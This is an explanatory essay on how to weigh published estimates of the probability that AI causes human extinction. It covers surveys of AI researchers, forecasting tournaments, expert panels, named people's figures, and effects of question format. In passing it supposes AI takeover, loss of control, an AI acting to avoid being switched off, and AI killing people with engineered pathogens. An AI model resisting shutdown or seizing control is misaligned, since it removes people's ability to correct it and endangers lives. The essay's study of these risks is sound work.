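# Estimating the Probability of Human Extinction from AI When Others Know More Than You

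## What is being estimated, and why is it hard for a non-specialist?

Some of the people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could end humanity, and many of them have estimated the probability. They worry mostly about systems more capable than today's, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes four ways a disaster could start, none of which requires an AI that hates people: a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, people use a working system to do harm, an organisation deploys a system carelessly, or competition pushes developers to weaken their safeguards.

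The number is usually called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or some comparably bad outcome. The term began as shorthand on the web forum LessWrong around 2009. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. It reached a far wider public in September 2026, when, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds. Estimates differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who puts it at effectively zero.

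### Which outcome, by when, and on what condition

"Doom" covers at least three outcomes. The first is extinction, which Sienicki and Sienicki define strictly as no living member of the species remaining. A 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. The tournament also asked about catastrophe, defined as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, but they took decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. The third outcome, existential catastrophe, includes extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's control over its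 future, or of its potential.

Catastrophe and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. If a pandemic made with AI's help killed two billion people and the rest recovered, that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Conversely, people could stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any say in where civilisation goes. Sienicki and Sienicki class that as existential, although nobody need die of it. The only ordering that always holds is that the probability someone gives to extinction cannot exceed the probability they give to existential catastrophe. How much lower it should be is a separate judgement. People are scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to reach everyone left.

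One person can give very different probabilities for different AI catastrophes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the danger, reprints both figures. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists a single p(doom) of about 50% for him. A reader who took that as his estimate of the chance of extinction would overstate it by a factor of more than two, and even the 20% is for the deaths of most people, not all.

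Survey questions can contain the same ambiguity. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Someone who answers 5% may mean 5% extinction, or 4.9% permanent disempowerment and 0.1% extinction. That version of the question also includes no date.

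An estimate of the probability of extinction can depend heavily on the deadline. Someone who expects superintelligence around 2080 can consistently put extinction by 2040 at almost nothing and extinction by 2120 at 30%. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the different questions people answer when they give a "p(doom)": whether AI kills everyone within five to ten years, whether it does so within 80 to 200 years, and whether everyone dies shortly after superintelligence arrives, given that it arrives.

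That last question carries a condition, and conditions need some arithmetic. Leaving aside extinction by lesser systems, and writing the bar for "given that",

P(AI causes extinction by 2100) = P(superintelligence by 2100) × P(AI causes extinction by 2100 | superintelligence by 2100).

Two people can agree that superintelligence would bring a 40% chance of extinction and still give very different overall figures. If one is 90% sure that somebody will build it this century and the other only 10% sure, their figures are 36% and 4%, and in public they would look like an alarmist and a sceptic. People who disagree on both questions can also reach the same figure. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely and would bring a 10% chance of extinction arrives at 9%, and so does someone who thinks it is 10% likely and would bring a 90% chance.

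Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, objects to p(doom) partly because people with the same number may have wildly different models. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, the forum post that records his objection, recommends at least separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon" with present techniques from the overall risk. Estimates also depend on what governments and companies do in the meantime, but people usually leave that assumption unstated, and a percentage alone does not reveal it. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that one person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent the disaster, and another because they think it could but won't.

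### Credence, calibration and odds

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability, with no standard method for estimating it and no historical data to draw on. A subjective probability, or credence, is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. (Whether a one-off event has a probability in any more objective sense is disputed.) A forecaster's credence of 0.2 in rain tomorrow describes how strongly they believe it will rain, and tomorrow's weather alone can't show it to be wrong.

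A forecaster's record over many days can show how well calibrated they are, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of fifty separate days. If it rains on about ten of them, the calibration is good, and if it rains on twenty-five, 20% was far too low. Luck makes the test a little less reliable. Even if 20% was exactly right, there would be fewer than seven wet days, or more than thirteen, about one time in five.

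Small probabilities are much harder to check against outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. There was a 37% chance of that result if 1% was right, and a 90% chance if the true probability was 0.1%. Even a hundred forecasts are therefore only weak evidence for distinguishing two probabilities that differ tenfold.

Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. Survival would also reveal little about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 20% and another puts it at 0.01%. If humanity is still here in 2101, that outcome favours the second forecaster by 99.99 to 80, or about 1.25 to 1. A reader who initially found the two equally credible should then favour the second by only about 56% to 44%. Forecasters can also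 be checked indirectly, by their record on other questions, but that evidence comes mostly from likelier events. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) puts the range of probabilities in which forecasters have been shown to be useful at roughly 5% to 95%.

Percentages have another drawback here, which is that they squash small numbers together. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p), and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 10 they look like this:

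| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +2.00 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −0.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |

The gap between 0.01% and 1% is less than one percentage point, while the gap between 10% and 20% is ten points. In log-odds (the base-10 logarithm of the odds), the first gap is 2 units and the second is about a third of a unit. Log-odds are the natural scale for evidence because, by Bayes' rule, a finding ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by ten, which adds 1 to the log-odds wherever a person starts. Someone at 0.01% needs two such findings to reach 1%, and two more to reach 50%. So people at 0.01% and 1% disagree about the evidence as much as people at 1% and 50% do, even though the first two both seem to be saying "very unlikely". For deciding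 how much effort prevention deserves, though, the plain probability is the better guide, since expected deaths rise in proportion to it.

### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on AI, and his p(doom) is among the most quoted, but he has given two different figures. In a Q&A posted online in June 2024 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he says (about 38 minutes in) that he actually thinks the risk of "the existential threat" is more than 50%. He adds that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower, and that a plausible figure which "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10 to 20%.

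The higher number is an independent impression, the credence a person reaches from the arguments and evidence alone. The lower one is an all-things-considered estimate, which also takes into account what others believe. An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments, but not on the bare fact that they hold their opinions. The wiki entry *independent impression* credits Gregory Lewis with an equivalent pair of terms, "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". A person can coherently hold both. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* starts from somebody who concludes that the experts are probably right, even though their own contrary judgement still seems correct to them. Hinton lowered his estimate from above 50% to between 10% and 20% out of respect for other people's opinions.

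Retellings of Hinton's estimate tend to give only one of his two figures. *If Anyone Builds It* gives only the one above 50%, and Growiec and Prettner list his estimate as about 50%. Press reports tend to give the other figure, 10 to 20%, but differ on the outcome it describes. In The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), it is the chance of human extinction within three decades. Axios reports it as the chance of extinction, with no date. TechSpot quotes Hinton giving 10 to 20% for AI taking over, which people might survive, and calling it "just a wild guess".

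Anyone combining specialists' estimates needs to know whether each estimate already takes other people's opinions into account. Suppose three specialists, each thinking alone, reach 50%, 5% and 5%. The average is 20%. If the first then lowers their estimate to 20% out of respect for the other two, an outsider who averages the published figures of 20%, 5% and 5% gets 10%, because the two lower opinions have been counted twice. Specialists seldom say which kind of estimate they are giving, though Hinton has done so once.

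### The outsider's position

A non-specialist can ask experts about most technical questions, but experts disagree about this one, and their credentials don't settle who is right. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three "godfathers of AI", have all won the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, yet Hinton and Bengio are alarmed while LeCun is not.

An outsider also can't count on discussion to resolve the experts' disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report on the same 2022 tournament, which brought specialists together with superforecasters, generalists with top records on short-term questions. The two groups had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. An outsider probably won't resolve the disagreement by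 reading the same arguments over a few evenings.

Choosing whom to believe also takes judgement, partly about the question in dispute. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* allows that people who will never study the question can reasonably defer to a rough consensus of people they trust. But it calls deferring to mainstream AI experts silly, on the grounds that many of them give the arguments little attention. That might be true, but a reader would have to think the arguments deserve attention before agreeing. A reader who finds them far-fetched will see the experts' indifference as sensible.

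An outsider still has several options. One is to follow the specialists anyway, which means choosing a group of them and a way to combine their estimates. Another is to follow the superforecasters, who at least have a scored record, though the Forecasting Research Institute itself describes that record as one of accuracy "over short time horizons". A person who trusts neither group can judge the question directly, perhaps by breaking it into steps and giving each a credence, but this relies on the knowledge that a non-specialist lacks. These approaches can be combined. Hinton reached his 10 to 20% by moving his independent impression towards other people's views, by an amount he seems to have chosen by feel.

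A person can also decline to give a number, as the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda did when an interviewer asked for one. He said he had no particular confidence in his answer, and that the custom of asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

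## What do the published estimates say, and how far apart are they?

Since 2022, several groups have estimated how likely AI is to cause disaster by 2100, and their median (middle) answers range from 0.38% to 25%. The groups did not all estimate the same outcome, so the table lists the outcome for each.

| Group and date | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
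| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | – | – | 5% (within 100 years) | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment (any cause) | – | – | 25% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | – |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | – |
| General public, 2022 | Extinction | 0.001% | 1% | 2% | – |
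| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | Catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | Catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% | – |

### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The most quoted survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is now three years old. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Each person received one of three versions of the extinction question at random. About half (1,321) estimated the probability of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority who gave very large numbers. Another 655 answered the same question with a 100-year limit, and their median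 was 5% and their mean 14.4%. The other 661 estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leads to the same outcome. Their median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. Assuming that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they divided 100% between possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for extremely bad effects was 5% and the mean was 9%. One respondent in ten gave at least 25%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more.

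The 2022 wave of the survey produced the same two medians, 5% without a deadline and 10% for loss of control. In the year between the waves, researchers' estimate of when such machines would have an even chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. An earlier arrival need not change the answer to a question without a deadline, but it does leave less time to prepare. Since the medians stayed the same, it is doubtful that many respondents derived their extinction figure from their expectations about progress.

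Katja Grace, who leads the survey at the research organisation AI Impacts, wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run a newer wave in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* appears to report that wave, since its sample size matches none of the earlier ones. Its subtitle describes the outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But the 2023 answers are still a standard benchmark, and a study from November 2026 uses them for an odd comparison.

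That study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), put the version of the question without a deadline, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' median answer was 10%, twice that of the human researchers. Their answers also varied far less, with the middle 90% running from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates. A typical model costing $16 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) answered about 13%, while one costing three cents answered 7%. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

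This matters to a non-specialist mainly because asking a chatbot is the easiest way to get a number. The answer will probably be near 10%, and the same answer from several chatbots will look like more of a consensus than it is. Kauk thinks the models plausibly reproduce an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' later training, and 18% of the models' explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who has already counted the human estimates should not count the chatbots as 241 further opinions.

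People who work on AI risk professionally give much higher figures than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the estimates lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine attendees gave estimates of 70% or more.

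The question did not mention AI, though AI was plainly on most respondents' minds. Respondents also meant different things by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, which this respondent thought would not necessarily make the future bad. Another would not count a world run by AIs as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. So 25% is not these respondents' estimate of extinction, which at least one of them considers much less likely.

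The leaders also expect powerful AI sooner. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that could automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025 was 2033. The researchers' date was 2047, but they answered more than two years earlier and about AI that could do every task, which is a stricter standard. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in risk estimates comes from the difference in dates.

Even higher numbers come from people who aren't specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before the event. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

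### Extinction alone: the 2022 tournament

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute designed their 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to get more careful answers than a survey can. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists worked through 59 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related topics. The question about extinction from AI by 2100 was answered by 88 superforecasters, so some summaries are wrong to list 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. The specialists came from several fields, and only 29 AI specialists answered that question.

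Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. They had background material on each topic, including earlier estimates, and had to explain their forecasts in writing. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners. For dates after 2030, participants therefore also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would answer, and the organisers rewarded those who came closest. They hoped that people who think carefully about a question would also be good at predicting other careful people's answers. Some evidence suggests that people with this skill are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same is true for long-range ones.

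On the AI question, participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The AI specialists' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. Estimates from a separate sample of the public were close to the specialists' for 2050 and 2100, but much closer to the superforecasters' for 2030.

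A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board, has arrived by 2070. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the 20-odd AI specialists who did. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, so a ninefold gap had shrunk to little more than twofold. The exact ratios are unreliable with so few specialists, but it looks as if the two groups disagreed more about when such AI would arrive, and how fast any harm would follow, than about whether it could eventually cause extinction.

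Superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 2.13% by 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction. The teams' written reasons help explain the gap. Forecasters with low estimates repeatedly argued that an AI would have to hunt down the roughly two million people in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, for no obvious gain. They added that an AI whose only goal was to avoid being switched off could leave these people alone. Forecasters with higher estimates replied that an AI could kill people without finding them one by one, for example with engineered pathogens or machines that copy themselves.

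The Forecasting Research Institute reports that specialists and superforecasters differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war. For all causes combined, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a person's estimate for AI comes partly from a general sense of how fragile the world is rather than from knowledge about AI.

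The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities for every risk. The top fifth of superforecasters at this task gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Karger and colleagues add that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were about the long run. They could have poor judgement, or they could just spend time with people who agree with them. Superforecasters are also a fairly small community, and their advantage in predicting answers came from knowing one another's views. They were no better than specialists at predicting what specialists would say.

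Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to reduce the various risks. The specialists also gave AI the largest share.

All of these forecasts are old by the standards of the field. Participants stopped revising them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How far apart people in one group are

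The medians don't show how much people within each group disagree. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. For comparison, 10% is 100 billion times one in a trillion.

The AI specialists' answers were closer together, but apart from two much lower ones, they were still spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90% of the superforecasters' and specialists' combined answers range from about one in a million to 37%.

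The very lowest estimates deserve little attention. No forecaster has the experience to tell one in a billion from one in a trillion, and the difference wouldn't change what anyone should do. Some of the zeros may just be rounding. But even without the strangest answers, the disagreement is large, since estimates of 0.01% and 10% are both well inside the ordinary range and differ by a factor of a thousand.

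The ratios between estimates are even larger for nearer dates. The AI specialists' answers for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude. Fifteen specialists in existential risk generally, whose answers for 2100 were within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, also disagreed widely about 2030.

One likely reason is that disagreement about timing produces larger ratios between estimates when the deadline is near. Two forecasters in 2022 might both think that superintelligence, once built, would bring a 10% chance of prompt extinction. If one gives it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the other 45%, their estimates of extinction by 2100 are 9% and 4.5%. If the first gives it a 2% chance of arriving by 2030, and the second, who thinks the technology needs decades, gives it one in a million, their estimates for 2030 are 0.2% and 0.00001%, a ratio of 20,000 to 1. The ratio grows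 even though they agree about the danger, because the second forecaster is almost certain that superintelligence won't arrive within eight years but much less sure that it won't arrive within 78.

In percentage points, however, the two forecasters in the same example are further apart for 2100 (4.5 points) than for 2030 (0.2 points).

### Catastrophe, with slow or rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has produced more recent forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the members as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who forecast every month. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The institute reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

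All the experts' figures for this question in the table depend on a scenario. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, which is five times as high. For 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%, a ratio of more than twelve.

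Each number assumes one scenario, so a reader who wants an overall estimate has to decide how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two scenarios and were equally likely, the medians would give about 6% by 2100. Somebody who thinks rapid progress is nearly certain should estimate close to 10%. These are estimates of catastrophe, and the chance of extinction should be lower. How much lower depends on how seriously the reader takes the logistical argument.

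The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, their median estimate is 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributes about two thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%. Some of the experts who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, a pandemic or war in which AI played a part might count as an AI catastrophe, even if no AI turned on its makers.

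The usual order of the groups reverses for a much smaller kind of disaster. The wave included a question about whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. So superforecasters don't play down every risk from AI. In 2022 their doubts began somewhere between a serious accident and the death of hundreds of millions. Some of the 2026 forecasters said they drew a line there because they expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one can happen.

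Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ widely because studies define "catastrophe" differently. A forum post entitled *New paper* summarises a study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The panel's estimates for the same year were 0.08% to 1%. A catastrophe in the study could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses with no deaths, while the panel's definition requires about 800 million deaths, so the same expert could have given both answers without contradiction.

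### What named people have said

Individuals' estimates get more attention than surveys, and in September 2026 they became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies in a post on X of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

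Some people took this for a blunder and others for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market launch that could value it at $2 trillion. But Hubinger's estimate is unusually clear about both the outcome and the date, with everyone dead by about 2036. It is also very high, even among worried experts. The median expert on the 2026 panel, assuming rapid progress, gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050. Hubinger gives at least twice that chance to everyone dying, about fourteen years sooner. The estimate is more than 300 times the superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction by 2050.

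Axios adds that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If Hubinger meant it that way, the figure is a weaker claim than a 10% chance of rain from a forecaster with a long record. Most of the 110 million views probably came from people who read such numbers as they would a weather forecast.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated the probability of catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something will go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He gave no date in either remark. Yoshua Bengio's much-quoted 20%, from 2023, is the probability of a "catastrophic"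 outcome, which also need not mean extinction.

A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on whether it refers to AI takeover or human extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time, though possibly over as long as 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover, so a list of p(doom)s could fairly give either 35% or 9% as his estimate.

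Lists of estimates usually give one number per person without saying which outcome it refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts eleven people's estimates in a single column, though it warns that their definitions of doom differ. The highest are from Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (over 95%), and the lowest is from Yann LeCun (less than 0.01%). Others report 99% for Yampolskiy, which means odds of 99 to 1 instead of 999 to 1.

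The figure listed for LeCun appears to be someone else's guess. He has declined to give an exact figure, but has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Taken literally, that would put the probability of extinction from AI this century below roughly one in a million, a hundred times lower than the upper limit in the list. He may have meant the comparison to dismiss the question. Gary Marcus, another well-known critic of current AI, hasn't given a number either. He calls extinction "pretty unlikely" but thinks AI has a fairly high chance of causing a disaster on the scale of Covid, so whether he counts as a sceptic depends on which outcome is being estimated.

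In 2021, David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written at length against high estimates of existential risk, reviewed a report on power-seeking AI systems and put the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Commenters on LessWrong were incredulous, but in the tournament a year later, more than a tenth of the superforecasters gave an even lower probability of extinction from AI by 2100.

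## How much do the numbers depend on who is asked and how?

When a survey asked the public for percentages, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same sample the question in a different form, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Specialists may have firmer views than the public, but their medians may also depend on who is asked and how.

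### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, says the graduates were mostly from the UK and the US. They answered in percentages, and their median estimate of the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%.

In a follow-up survey, participants first read ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning in a person's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million. For extinction from AI it was 1 in 30 million, a fall by a factor of 600,000. Some summaries pair the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, but those are answers to different questions.

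The institute changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell which mattered. People who have just read about lightning and presidents may infer that extinction is also rare. The format could also matter by itself, because most everyday percentages, such as the chance of rain, are well above zero. To separate these effects, researchers could show one group the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and have another group answer as "1 in X" after seeing only commonplace examples, such as the roll of a die.

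*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) independently reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20", although the two are equal. This effect of format could push answers in the direction that the institute found. If "1 in 20" sounds more alarming than "5%", someone who feels that extinction is unlikely will need a smaller probability to express that feeling in that format. But the effect seems unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000, so the examples probably account for much of the difference.

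The lower answers are no more believable than the higher ones. A chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year, and at that rate humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. Few respondents can have meant that. Most probably had no probability in mind until the survey required one, and then based their answer on whatever was on the page.

Morris (2023), writing with the institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is once they are made to think about it. A survey about extinction makes people think about such a probability, so its answers may be too high. The institute planned to test other methods, such as asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

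### Would specialists' answers move as much?

Katja Grace defends the survey of AI researchers against this worry in the AI Impacts FAQ. Suppose a researcher believes the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number. They would naturally enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were confused attempts to express minuscule numbers too. Grace adds that, to her knowledge, the huge drop has appeared only once, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.

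She also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who think about the subject a lot should have come across such examples and given low probabilities. But those who had thought about it a lot gave probabilities that were similar to the rest's or somewhat higher.

The whole-number argument works well against the idea that researchers have a tiny probability in mind and write it down badly, but less well against the possibility that they have no particular probability in mind and 5% is just a comfortable way to write "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The argument from experience also has a weakness, since people who find the danger far-fetched have less reason to keep thinking about it.

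An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among specialists, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be large. If a change of format lowered the specialists' answers a hundredfold, the tournament's 3% would become 0.03%.

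AI researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two wordings to ask when machines will be able to do all human work. Among respondents asked when machines could do every task, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Among those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, it reached 50% in 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first, but the researchers put it 69 years later.

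By comparison, the researchers' answers about disaster varied little with the wording. Three of the four wordings gave a median of 5%, and Grace reasonably counts this in the survey's favour. However, every version asked for percentages, and none gave examples of rare events for comparison. The agreement shows that small changes in the description of the outcome don't matter much, but the survey didn't test what would happen if researchers had to fill in "1 in X".

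Smaller changes of format also affect the public's answers. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll of Americans in which people who chose from buttons showing ranges gave substantially lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number. The pollsters think the buttons labelled "<1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer feel more acceptable.

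### Who answers, and who doesn't

A more common criticism of the researchers' 5% is that worried people are more likely to complete a survey about AI. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published at the six venues in 2022, found email addresses for 92% of them and offered $50 for taking part. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the people contacted responded.

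That is not a low rate for a survey of this kind. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for a mailing list this large was about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, with similar recruitment, had a 4% response rate.

Grace's argument in the AI Impacts FAQ relies mainly on what people knew when they decided whether to take part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Some recipients may have recognised the organisers or remembered an earlier wave, but most probably did not know that extinction would come up. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

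About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the final page, and on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace works out a worst case, in which the least worried 5% quit early and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. Adding those people back would still leave the median answer at 5%.

Respondents with little interest in the subject provide the best evidence that an influx of AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. When asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

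We still know little about the 85% who didn't respond, and a modest difference between them and the respondents could move the median. On the broader question about AI's long-run effects, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. If only 48% of the non-respondents would have done so, the share among everyone contacted would be just under half, and the median would fall slightly below 5%. The non-respondents would have to hold very different views from the respondents for the median to fall to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

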